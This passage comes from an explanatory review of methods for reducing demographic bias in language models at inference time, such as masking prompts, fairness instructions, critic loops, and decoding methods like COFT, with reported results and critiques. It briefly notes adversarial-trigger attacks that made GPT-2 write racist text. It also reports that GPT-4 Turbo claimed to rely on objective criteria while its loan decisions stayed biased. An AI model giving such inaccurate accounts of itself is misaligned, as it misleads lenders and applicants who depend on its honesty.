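The model does the guessing, hiding, adding and predicting, and only the random draw and the vote happen outside it. A stereotype matters more at some of these steps than at others. If the model makes every inserted man sound like a surgeon in step 3, this affects texts originally about men and women alike, because the inserted sex is random. But if it guesses "nurse" in step 1 because the text says "she", or describes women's work in softer terms in step 2, the original sex can still influence the final answer.

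### What the experiments found

Cotta and Maddison tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 70B on five tasks. The models had to judge:

- whether an online comment was toxic (the attribute was the sex, race or religion of the people mentioned);
- whether a biography described a nurse or a surgeon (sex);
- whether to approve requests such as a higher credit line (race, sex or age);
- whether clinical notes showed alcohol abuse, past or present (employment);
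- whether other shoppers would find a fashion review helpful (whether the review was positive).

They measured SI-bias, the largest gap in positive predictions between two groups in any stratum:

SI-bias = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Z = z₁) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Z = z₂)|

S was the true label for comments, biographies and clinical notes, and no S was used for the other two tasks. The table gives SI-bias in percentage points, first under the ordinary prompt and then under out-of-context prompting.

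| Task and attribute | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, sex | 12 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 14 → 12 |
| Comments, race | 18 → 12 | 20 → 10 | 18 → 8 |
| Comments, religion | 34 → 6 | 18 → 10 | 24 → 22 |
| Biographies, sex | 16 → 10 | 10 → 8 | 17 → 6 |
| Requests, race | 8 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 5 |
| Requests, sex | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Requests, age | 6 → 2 | 8 → 3 | 8 → 6 |
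| Clinical notes, employment | 10 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 20 → 20 |
| Reviews, sentiment | 60 → 19 | 22 → 3 | 7 → 3 |

Bias fell in 23 of the 27 settings, stayed the same in two and rose in two. The best alternatives were an instruction to avoid stereotypes, which reduced bias in 14 settings, and a request to reason step by step, which reduced it in 13. The largest reduction, 41 points, was for the tone of reviews, which is not a demographic attribute. Averaged over the seven rows on sex, race, religion and age, SI-bias fell from 13.7 to 5.9 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 9.8 to 5.8 for GPT-4-turbo and from 12.4 to 8.8 for Llama. Average F1 scores changed by no more than 0.05.

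Each figure comes from 200 examples, 50 for each combination of two labels and two groups, so one changed answer can move the result by 2 points. GPT-4-turbo's improvement from 6 to 4 on sex in comments could come from a changed answer on one comment. If a model answers "yes" for about half of each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 20 points. The sizes of individual reductions are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain 23 falls and two rises, even allowing for settings that share the same data.

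The GPT-4-turbo experiments used one rewrite instead of three because of the model's price, so their results involved no vote. The theorem requires only a single random draw, and bias still fell in eight of nine settings. In a further test of Qwen 1.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the method reduced bias at almost every size.

Cotta and Maddison compared their method with other prompts, but not with deleting the attribute or stopping after step 2, so their results don't show whether inserting a random attribute has any benefit beyond removing the real one.

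Cotta and Maddison tested individual invariance separately, with artificial texts. Irrelevant words tend to influence GPT-4o-mini's answers. For example, it gave eucalyptus salad as the favourite food of a man described as liking koalas. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short paragraphs that combined a preference, such as a favourite animal, with three background facts. Each fact had two possible values, so each task had eight imaginary people. They then counted how many of the eight got the same answer whatever the preference.

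Out-of-context prompting did better than the ordinary prompt in all three tasks, and its results improved as S included more of the background facts, though not steadily in one task. Even when S included all three facts, no task had consistent answers for all eight people. Cotta and Maddison attribute the shortfall to imperfect rewriting. With only eight people per task, each one changes the result by 12.5 percentage points.

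### Can a model rewrite a text without leaving traces?

All these models are now old, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of the method on current ones. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested related ways of hiding attributes in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied race and sex, and measured how far each answer was from the same model's answer when the text mentioned neither.

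The average distance from truly blind answers was 3.85 logits for GPT-4.1 and 1.34 for Qwen. Christian and Mazor then placed a redacted version later in the same conversation and told the model to consider only that. The systematic differences between groups disappeared, but the distance grew to 7.25 and 3.81 logits. When a fresh copy of the model saw only the redacted text and reported its answer to the original model, the original mostly adopted that answer, which moved its answers much closer to the blind ones. For rewriting methods, this is a reason to keep the original text out of the prompt that asks for the decision, as step 4 does.

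For those tests, Christian and Mazor supplied the redacted text themselves. When the models did the redacting, GPT-4.1 removed every explicit statement of the person's race or sex but left gendered pronouns in 18% or 33% of its texts, depending on the instruction. Qwen left them in 65% or 78%. Those instructions did not specify what to remove, so the more explicit obfuscation prompt may work better, but a rewrite still needs checking before use.

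Subtler traces of a person's sex are harder to check for than pronouns. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models wrote German résumés from the same qualifications under different names. Classifiers could still recover the candidate's sex with the names removed and the wording gender-neutral. A rewriting model that has seen the original name could add such subtle signals while removing the obvious ones.

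A method can also correct bias while the model writes its answer. *COFT* (2026) reports that its method, which works this way, balances low bias and useful output better than neutral rewriting of the input.

### Choosing S, and attributes that matter

The user's choice of S sets the standard that out-of-context prompting aims for, and the user can't tell from data alone whether that choice is right. For biographies, Cotta and Maddison assume that a person's occupation shapes the text, so they use occupation as S. Without it, the method would aim to predict "surgeon" for equal shares of men and women, even if most of the nurses in the data were women. Using the true label as S is also risky because labels can be biased, as arrest records are.

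The theorem also requires a version of the text in which only the attribute and its effects differ. Cotta and Maddison call the model's ability to write one their strongest assumption, since training data rarely show the same person with two different attributes. For some people, no plausible version exists. For example, a 25-year-old can't have 30 years of experience. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) considers masking sex and race reasonable in triage but warns that other clinical tasks may require knowing a patient's sex, because some symptoms differ between men and women.

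Removing an attribute can destroy evidence even when the attribute seems irrelevant. In the clinical task, Cotta and Maddison used an obfuscation prompt to have the model hide any mention of the patient's work. If a note says a man lost his job after arriving at work drunk, a thorough rewrite would delete one of the best signs of the alcohol abuse the model is supposed to detect. Cotta and Maddison do not think their tests are enough to justify using language models in very sensitive areas such as making or enforcing public policy.

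One safeguard is to decide case by case whether the attribute matters. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for a method that retrains the model. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, they built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether that difference should affect a correct answer. They trained the model to respond consistently only on pairs where the difference should not matter. A hospital could apply the same check before rewriting a file, and send the model the unchanged file when the patient's sex or age is relevant.

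## Can added phrases, instructions or a critic reduce bias?

A user can also leave a person's details unchanged and add something to the prompt, such as a phrase that shifts what the model writes or an instruction to be fair. Or a second model can check each answer and send it back for revision. These methods all work with closed models, except for an automatic search for the best phrase, which normally needs the model's weights.

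### Adversarial triggers

An adversarial trigger is a short string of tokens that pushes a model's output in a chosen direction, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used triggers as an attack and found a nonsensical six-token string that made the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce racist text. The string also worked on a version three times as large.

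Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, used the same kind of search to reduce bias. They started with prompts such as "The man was described as" and 302 sample endings that put a person in a negative, neutral or positive light, such as "a thief" or "an inspiration for her students". The search then works as follows:

1. Put a placeholder, "the the the the the the", in front of every prompt.
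2. Replace one token at a time, choosing the replacement that most improves a score.
3. Stop when no replacement improves the score any further.

Let F(r, d) be the total log-probability the model gives to sample endings of type r after the trigger and the prompts about group d. With equal weights, the score for two groups is:

F(neutral, 1) + F(positive, 1) + F(neutral, 2) + F(positive, 2) − F(negative, 1) − F(negative, 2)

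This formula rewards kinder text about both groups without comparing them, so the gap between them narrows only if the group that was worse off gains more.

Sheng and colleagues tested trigger phrases on DialoGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-2. They asked it questions such as "What was Shanice known for?" and had a classifier rate how favourably each reply presented the person. Without a trigger, the average rating was 0.30 for Black names and 0.37 for White names. With one, the averages were 0.53 and 0.52, and the results were almost the same for names that the search for triggers had not used.

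The original gap is less certain than the paper's z-score of 22.7 suggests. When Sheng and colleagues split the names at random 100 times, the gaps between the two halves had a standard deviation of 0.03, so the real gap of 0.07 is a little over two standard deviations from zero. The paper's z-score is much higher apparently because it was calculated with a standard error that shrinks as the number of random splits grows.

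People can also write triggers by hand. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions contained violence. They then put a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt. Averaged over 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent completions fell to 46%. With the six best adjectives, it fell to 20% of 120 new completions, compared with 13% to 15% for Christians. With samples this small, chance could explain the remaining difference.

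*Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (Venkit, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2 to write 100 stories about the people of each of 193 countries. It scored the stories from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), then repeated the test with "hopeful" and "hard-working" in front of the nationality. The table groups countries by number of internet users.

| Internet users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
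| High | 0.495 | 0.351 |
| Upper-middle | 0.256 | 0.326 |
| Lower-middle | 0.241 | 0.422 |
| Low | 0.176 | 0.400 |

Before the change, the low group scored 0.319 below the high group. Afterward it scored 0.049 above, though Venkit and colleagues found no significant difference between the high group and the others. Individual countries still differed widely. South Sudan's score rose from −0.728 to 0.170, almost exactly the 0.169 of human-written articles, but France's rose from 0.375 to 0.672, well above the 0.501 of its human-written articles. The scoring tool counts positive and negative words, so repeating "hopeful" would raise a story's score without making it fairer.

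### Does a flattering phrase remove the bias or cover it?

GPT-3's completions suggest that a phrase added to the prompt changes the subject rather than counteracting the model's associations. If the phrase worked by contradicting the stereotype, "calm" should have been among the best adjectives, but Abid and colleagues found that it had no significant effect. "Luxurious" worked much better, and the stories that followed were often about money and expensive meals, though in one the two men still robbed a bank. Extending the prompt so that the two Muslims walked into a mosque "to worship peacefully" did not stop the violent completions either.

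The triggers that Sheng and colleagues found had similar side effects. One contained fragments of the names of a camera brand and a conservation charity, and GPT-2 then wrote about photography and nature. Another began with "MIT". DialoGPT had earlier answered the question about Shanice with "Fighting people?". With this trigger, it called her a professor at MIT, a more flattering answer that had no more basis than the first.

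A correction tied to a group label can also miss other cues, such as personal names. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3, to produce less toxic text, and it seldom wrote violent completions about "Muslims". But in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) replaced group labels with common religious names, and violent completions became several times as frequent, with a larger increase for Muslim names. InstructGPT's correction came from training, but a sentence about "Muslims" added to the prompt could easily fail in the same way when the rest of the prompt contains only a name.

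Specific facts about a person may reduce bias more than praise does. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) found fewer violent completions when prompts named Muslim celebrities from non-violent fields. They suggest that information about an individual can steer a model away from a stereotype.

In their survey, Gupta and colleagues warn that inference-time methods, including these phrases, can "give a false impression of debiasing". Hiding a bias could still help a reader who sees only the output, if it worked reliably. The broadest test of triggers, in *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), gave mixed results. When a trigger was added to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the share of toxic or negative text fell on three of six sets of prompts and rose on the other three, in one case from 11.9% to 17.2%.

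Esiobu and colleagues also measured the share of demographic groups that the model wrote about negatively more often than its overall rate. With the trigger, this share fell on four of the five sets that allowed the comparison and stayed the same on the fifth. Human raters agreed that the trigger had reduced bias. The trigger therefore made the model treat groups somewhat more evenly, but it did not reliably make the text less hostile.

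### Instructions to be fair

Added phrases that praise a group are unsuitable for decisions. Telling a lender that one group is hard-working, for example, gives it a reason to favour that group's applicants. An instruction that applies to everyone avoids this problem.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested such instructions on Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 scenarios, ranging from parole and visas to refunds, in which "yes" was the better answer for the person concerned. In one, a firm must decide whether to hire an accountant with excellent references but little experience. Combining nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 versions of each scenario, or 9,450 prompts in all.

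They took the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next token and converted them to log-odds:

y = log[p / (1 − p)], where p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

They then fitted a regression to all the results:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

X contains each person's age, gender and race, and β is the average effect of each attribute. The term Zu lets both the rate of "yes" answers and the effect of each attribute vary between scenarios, and ε is the remaining error. The discrimination score is the estimated effect of an attribute relative to a white man aged 60, so zero means no difference and a negative score means worse treatment.

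A score of 1 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. Tamkin and colleagues chose this scale because differences in raw probability would hide bias in easy cases, where the probability is already near 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

Without added instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and it was less favourable to people over 60. Race had a smaller effect when a name suggested it than when the prompt stated it. Emotional wording tended to increase the differences, and a formal list of facts reduced them.

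Two instructions worked especially well, separately or together. One told the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. The other told it that the profile included them only because of a technical quirk, and asked what it would decide without them. With either instruction, the average score over seven attributes was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. The other wordings tested included a statement that avoiding discrimination was "really" important, with "really" repeated up to four times, and a request to think aloud about avoiding bias before deciding. Some of these other wordings had only a moderate effect.

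An instruction could also lower the score by making the model give everyone the same answer. That did not happen here, since decisions under the two best instructions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. But the scenarios have no correct answers, so the correlation doesn't show whether the decisions were good. A stricter test would compare these decisions with those made on prompts that omit the attributes, as Christian and Mazor did.

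The best instructions removed both favourable treatment of some groups and unfavourable treatment of others. People who support affirmative action may not want to remove the favourable treatment. Tamkin and colleagues don't take a side and describe their prompts as a dial for controlling the amount of discrimination.

A much shorter instruction reduced bias on real mortgage applications. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the mortgage study described above, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and gave them interest rates 0.35 points higher. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to both the approval and interest rate questions eliminated the approval gap, including among applicants with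 low credit scores, and reduced the interest rate gap to 0.14 points. On the average loan of $334,000, the remaining gap would cost a Black borrower about $10,000 in extra interest over 30 years.

The two results probably differ because approval is a yes-or-no decision and most applicants in the study were approved. A small remaining bias would rarely turn one of these approvals into a rejection, but it can still raise an interest rate slightly. An employer or lender who checks only final decisions could wrongly conclude that the instruction had removed the bias.

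When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it replied that it relied on objective criteria, but this answer did not predict its actual decisions. The model could also recite fair-lending law, but it applied the law's principle much more consistently when the prompt mentioned bias.

### Why instructions work in some tests and fail in others

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Tamkin and Bowen changed only the person's attributes, so a model that fully obeyed the instruction would show no bias. Gregio and colleagues compared groups of different people, as did Cotta and Maddison in most of their tasks, and instructions often left gaps between the groups. Such gaps can remain even if a model obeys the instruction, because the people also differ in other ways.

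How the prompt conveys the attribute probably matters too. Bowen and colleagues point out that a model should find it easy to ignore race when the application states it as a separate item. A model told to ignore race may not apply that instruction to clues such as a neighbourhood, a hobby or a writing style. However, a later version of their mortgage study, which also conveys race through names and places, reports that simple prompts can reduce the disparities with little downside.

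Some models also follow instructions better than others. Esiobu and colleagues found that added prompts had no significant effect on bias in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, the prompts reduced toxic or negative text by 28% on average. The two models also differ in their training data, so size may not fully explain the difference.

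Reducing negative text did not always make the treatment of groups more equal. On one set of prompts about six groups, BlenderBot's negative text fell from 34.6% to 20.0%, but the number of groups with more than their share of it rose from three to four.

Tests on short, tidy prompts may also overstate how reliably instructions reduce bias. Tamkin's descriptions of people are a paragraph long, and Bowen's are a list of about a dozen items. Similar instructions have failed in more realistic hiring prompts.

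### A critic that sends answers back

The model has to apply an instruction while it writes, whereas a critic loop checks the answer afterwards. One model writes the answer, a second (the critic) looks for unfairness, and a third revises the answer until the critic approves it.

Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, built such a loop from two inexpensive models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The critic, which they call a judge, receives the answer and 15 rules drawn from OpenAI's usage policies and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. One rule forbids judging or classifying people by sensitive attributes. The judge doesn't receive the user's question, so its wording cannot affect the verdict. If the judge finds a violation, it names the rule, quotes the offending words and gives a reason. The reviser receives these comments, the question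 and all the rejected versions, then writes a new version. The loop has no limit on the number of rounds.

To test the loop on difficult cases, the researchers started with 360 prompts covering nine kinds of bias. GPT-4o mini answered each prompt and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answer. If the answer passed, a tester model had up to four attempts to make the prompt more provocative, for example by wording it more directly or by asking for causes, typical traits or differences between groups. The researchers kept the 262 prompts that led to at least one answer the judge rated unfair and discarded the other 98.

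They then ran these prompts through all eight ways of assigning the two models to the three roles.

| Writer | Judge | Reviser | Violations found | Average rounds | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | Claude | 221 | 1.37 | 5 |
| GPT | Claude | Claude | 368 | 1.70 | 3 |
| GPT | Claude | GPT | 398 | 1.76 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | GPT | 445 | 1.74 | 10 |
| GPT | GPT | Claude | 613 | 2.10 | 40 |
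| GPT | GPT | GPT | 621 | 2.20 | 9 |
| Claude | GPT | Claude | 675 | 2.15 | 7 |
| Claude | GPT | GPT | 1,763 | 4.03 | 144 |

The choice of judge separates Parziale and colleagues' results more cleanly than the contrast they emphasise, between loops that use one model family and loops that mix two. Every loop with GPT as judge recorded more violations than any loop with Claude as judge, even when the writer and reviser were the same. GPT may have caught unfairness that Claude missed, or it may have objected to harmless answers. Telling which would require human ratings of the same answers.

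Every answer in all eight loops ended up "compliant", which in this study means only that the judge approved it. Each loop continues until the judge approves, so the 100% rate shows that every loop eventually stopped. The judge would approve an evasive reply that breaks no rule, and the paper reports no separate check of whether the final answers were fair or still useful.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the reviser never fixes an unfair answer and the judge wrongly approves it 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge has a 64% chance of approving the answer within 20 rounds (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Limiting the number of rounds and having a person handle any answers still not approved would reduce this risk.

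A more basic limitation is that the judge reads one answer at a time. "I recommend declining this application" breaks no rule, even if the same model would have approved an identical application under another name. To find that kind of bias, the judge would need the answers to both versions. Parziale and colleagues took their prompts from SCOPE, which contains 120,640 pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, but they treated each prompt separately. Their results therefore don't show whether two people who differ only in their group would get equivalent answers after revision.

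## Can bias be corrected token by token?

A model writes one token at a time, so a correction can act at every step, whereas a critic works on finished answers. Some methods run the model on two versions of a prompt and compare the scores it gives every possible next token. They lower the scores of tokens whose scores depend on the person's group or on a stereotype, pick a token, add it to both versions and repeat.

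In some of these methods, the second version of the prompt includes an instruction to write something biased, and the correction steers the model away from the resulting output. In others, the second version hides the person's demographic group, and the correction steers the model towards what it would write without that information.

### Asking for bias in order to avoid it

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) proposed an early method that provokes bias on purpose. The researchers had found that larger models could often recognise offensive text. When they asked GPT-2 XL whether a text contained, for example, a threat, its answers matched those of an automatic rating tool 72.7% of the time, while the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance.

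Their method, self-debiasing, puts a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" before the prompt. Let p(w) be the probability of token w after the ordinary prompt, p_b(w) its probability after the prompt with the added sentence, and Δ(w) = p(w) − p_b(w). The new probability of w is proportional to:

- p(w) if Δ(w) ≥ 0
- p(w) × e^(λΔ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0

The software lowers the probability of tokens that the added sentence makes more likely, and a larger λ lowers it further. To correct for several problems at once, it computes Δ for each added sentence and uses the lowest value.

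The formula uses absolute differences in probability, so it can let through rare words that are strong signs of bias. Suppose the added sentence raises a token's probability from 10% to 16%. Then Δ is −0.06, and with λ = 50 the formula multiplies the original 10% by e⁻³, or about 0.05. That leaves 0.5% before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If a rare token instead goes from 0.1% to 0.5%, its probability has risen fivefold, which is a much stronger sign that it belongs to biased text. But Δ is only −0.004, so the token loses just 18% of its probability.

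Telling the model to avoid bias would be simpler, but Schick and colleagues point out that models of that time often handled negation incorrectly, and that "The following text is not racist" suggests a text that has something to do with racism.

They tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 sentence openings known to draw offensive text from many models. The rating tool checked the continuations for six problems, including threats, profanity and attacks on identity. With λ = 100, the average rate of these problems fell from 39.4% to 17.6%. Identity attacks, the problem closest to demographic bias, fell from 18.2% to 6.5%. On a sample of 100 openings, human raters found fewer problems than the tool did, but the average rate also fell, from 25.2% to 12.7%.

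The method did less for stereotypes. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no preference for the stereotypical sentence, it lowered the score of RoBERTa, an older model, from 65.5% to 58.8%. On pairs about sexual orientation, all three models tested got worse, and the smallest went from 67.9% to 77.4%. Schick and colleagues suspect this happened because both sentences in a pair can be hostile, as in "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight guys. A request for discriminatory text then makes both sentences more likely, and the penalty no longer separates them.

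### Does the added sentence matter?

If self-debiasing works as described, asking for polite text instead of rude text should reverse its effect. *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (Morabito, Kabbara and Emami, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 Large with 1,200 similar prompts. It also tested replacing the descriptions of offensive language with random characters, and replacing the whole added sentence with a blank space.

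| Text added before the prompt | Average rate of the six problems | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 22.2% | |
| Original descriptions, such as "rude, disrespectful" | 9.7% | 56% |
| Opposite descriptions, such as "polite, respectful" | 13.0% | 42% |
| Random characters | 15.8% | 29% |
| A blank space | 19.0% | 14.5% |

About three quarters of the reduction remained when the added sentence was changed to mean the opposite. The original wording worked best, so the model made some use of its meaning, but much of the benefit came from something other than recognising offensive language.

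GPT-2's limited ability to follow instructions may be partly responsible. Morabito and colleagues also tested a plain instruction to be polite and kind. Reversing it made GPT-3's text much worse, as it should, but not GPT-2's. They could not test self-debiasing on GPT-3 because OpenAI did not disclose the model's full probabilities.

Another objection is that the provoked text represents only a single, prejudiced viewpoint. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines next-token probabilities from several versions of the input, one for each social group. The method is for models that answer questions about images, and it creates the versions by editing the model's internal representation of the image. The paper reports that this reduced gender bias about occupations by an average of 61% on one benchmark.

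### Hiding the group: COFT

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram developed *COFT*, short for Chain of Fair Thought, which compares the original prompt with a masked one. The method works as follows:

1. **Masking.** Software replaces each word that reveals the person's group with neutral placeholders. It uses one placeholder per token, so every later word keeps its position.
2. **Mixing.** At each step, the model computes logits for both versions, z for the original and z_m for the masked one. The software mixes them with a weight λ between 0 and 1: z_new = (1 − λ)z + λz_m.
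3. **Filtering.** A token stays available only if its probability reaches a threshold τ both in the mixture and in the masked version.
4. **Choosing.** The software draws one of the remaining tokens according to the mixed probabilities and adds it to both versions. If no token passes the filter, which happened in fewer than 1% of steps in the tests, it takes the likeliest token in the mixture.

Mixing logits changes the odds between two tokens in a predictable way:

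new odds = (original odds)^(1 − λ) × (masked odds)^λ

Suppose the original prompt makes "he" four times as likely as "she", while the masked prompt makes them equally likely. With λ = 0.5, the new odds are 4^0.5 × 1^0.5, or 2 to 1. Setting λ to 1 would remove the remaining preference by using only the masked prompt, but masking can also delete information the model needs. If the software masks "Jewish" in "The Jewish holiday begins at sundown", the prompt no longer specifies what kind of holiday it is.

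The paper reports its weight inconsistently. One table gives 0.55 to 0.60, which would turn odds of 4 to 1 into between about 1.7 and 1.9 to 1. Another gives about 0.4, which would reduce them only to about 2.3 to 1.

One of the paper's examples is "Police stopped a Latino driver for a broken taillight. Who likely received a ticket?" The masked version hides "Latino".

| Answer | Original | Masked | Mixed |
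|---|---|---|---|
| the Latino driver | 38% | 5% | 12% |
| the driver | 22% | 34% | 29% |

With a threshold of 6%, the filter rejects "the Latino driver" because its probability in the masked version is only 5%. The new answer, "the driver", refers to the same person, so the more useful change is in the explanation that follows, which now attributes the ticket to the taillight instead of to the driver looking suspicious.

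In a second example, COFT over-corrects. After "The nurse finished rounds and then he prepared the reports and", the uncorrected model continues with "he filed his notes", while the model with COFT writes "they filed their notes". The prompt had already stated that this nurse was a man, so "he" was not a stereotype.

### How much bias did COFT remove?

The experiments covered six older open-weight models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen2 families. The table shows results for Llama 2 13B, and lower numbers are better in every case. BOLD contains prompts about demographic groups, and Utrecht contains hiring data.

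| Test | No correction | Self-debiasing | COFT | Reduction with COFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, bias score | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 37% |
| BBQ, biased answers | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 48% |
| BOLD, toxic text | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.079 | 36% |
| Utrecht, gap in positive decisions | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.118 | 36% |
| COMPAS, group gap | 0.161 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 26% |

*COFT* summarises its results as reductions of 30% to 55%, with a median of 38%. The COMPAS gap fell by 25% to 30%, less than that median in every model. One likely reason is that the masked record still includes a defendant's earlier charges.

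The sixth test, CrowS-Pairs, may even show a deterioration. The paper defines the score as 100 minus the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, and counts a rise from 58.7 to 63.5 as an improvement. If that definition is right, the model went from preferring the stereotypical sentence in 41.3% of pairs to preferring it in 36.5%. Since 50% means no preference, the model already leaned against the stereotypes, and COFT moved it further from balance.

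Mixing reduced bias more than filtering did. Averaged over the bias tests, Llama 2 13B scored 0.149 with mixing alone, 0.171 with filtering alone and 0.129 with both. In a test of Mistral-7B-Instruct on StereoSet and BBQ, COFT also left less bias than the masked prompt alone. The filter presumably explains this, because mixing moves the output back towards the original prompt and so can't reduce bias below the masked prompt's level.

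### What the statistical guarantee covers

COFT comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is unusual for a method of this kind. To set the threshold, the user runs the method on calibration texts and records how probable each reference next token was in the mixture and in the masked version, keeping the lower figure. The threshold is then low enough to retain a chosen share of these reference tokens, 1 − α. The experiments used α = 0.10, which gives:

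P(the reference token is in the allowed set) ≥ 0.90

This holds if new cases could be shuffled with the calibration cases without changing the statistics. When the researchers changed the style or topic of the prompts, the measured share dropped from 91% to 88% and 87%.

The theorem limits how often the filter removes the reference token, but not how often it lets a biased token through. A filter that allowed every token would therefore satisfy the guarantee, so the evidence that COFT reduces bias comes from the experiments and not from the proof.

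The guarantee is also an average over cases. If half the texts are about men and half about women, the filter could keep 95% of the reference tokens in texts about men and 85% in texts about women and still meet the 90% target. It would then lose the reference token three times as often in texts about women.

The guarantee also does not cover whole answers. With a risk of up to 10% at each token, the simplest lower bound on the chance of keeping every reference token in an answer of T tokens is 1 − 0.10T. This bound reaches zero at ten tokens, and the main experiments allowed up to 256. *COFT* suggests calibrating a score for the whole sequence instead, which would give a usable bound for longer answers, but that bound would still apply to keeping reference tokens, not to bias.

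How strict the filter was is also unclear. The worked examples use a threshold of 6%, which at most 16 tokens can reach at once. Yet the paper reports that the filter let through about 10% of the vocabulary on average, which for Llama 2 would be more than 3,000 tokens. A filter that loose would block only very unlikely tokens.

### Missed cues and missing scores

COFT can reduce the influence of a word only if the software masks it. It finds these words with a list from the user or a program that recognises names, nationalities, religions and similar terms. If the software misses a mention of a women's college that makes one answer four times as likely as another, the mention has the same effect in both versions of the prompt, so mixing their odds still gives 4 to 1.

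Masking one attribute can also leave another in place. On BBQ questions that combine gender and race, the measured bias was 0.24 when COFT masked one attribute at a time and 0.11 when it masked both.

A model can apply a stereotype even when the prompt doesn't state a person's group. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second goal to counterfactual invariance, which is that a model should not guess a person's group from a word such as "doctor" or "nurse". COFT pursues only invariance. If a prompt mentions a doctor without giving their sex, COFT has nothing to mask, so its two versions of the prompt are identical and a model that assumes the doctor is a man will continue to do so. Self-debiasing could still act on such a prompt, because it doesn't depend on finding particular words.

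Both methods need next-token scores for two prompts at every step and control over which token comes next, so neither works with a closed service that returns only text.

### Writing several continuations and choosing one

*BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can work with closed models because it reads only text. The main model writes up to eight candidate passages of 128 tokens. A second model, called a reward model, scores them for fairness and keeps the best four. The main model extends these into up to eight longer candidates, and the process repeats until the text reaches 512 tokens. The method then outputs the highest-scoring candidate.

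The reward model also works by comparing token probabilities, but between two models instead of two prompts. Cheng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3 8B on 4,195 pairs of more and less biased responses, and kept a reference copy without that training. A passage's score is:

r = Σ wₖ × log[π(yₖ) / π_ref(yₖ)]

Here yₖ is the k-th token, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference copies give it. A token raises the score if the fairness training made it more likely. The weight wₖ decreases over the passage, so earlier tokens count for more.

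GPT-4 graded the results, with higher scores meaning more bias. When models continued a given text, the average score over age, gender, race and religion fell from 16.5 to 10.5 for Llama 3 8B, and from 13.2 to 10.4 for GPT-4o. In longer conversations designed to draw out bias, GPT-4 rated 47% of GPT-4o's conversations as biased, down from 64%, averaged over six types of conversation. The reward model can only choose among texts the main model writes, so the output will still be biased if all eight candidates are.

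Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, applied a chooser to single words. Process reward models come from research on mathematical reasoning, where they check each step of a solution. Raheem used GPT-4o-mini in this role, with no special training, and had it rate each proposed word for fairness and fluency. The study compared three ways of using such ratings or advice:

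- picking the best of eight candidate words;
- having the judge explain what is wrong with a word, so that the model can revise it;
- having the model check its own word against eight written principles.

The table gives average fairness ratings for 100 English sentences with one missing word. A rating of 1 means completely fair.

| Model | No correction | Best of eight | Judge's critique | Self-check |
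|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

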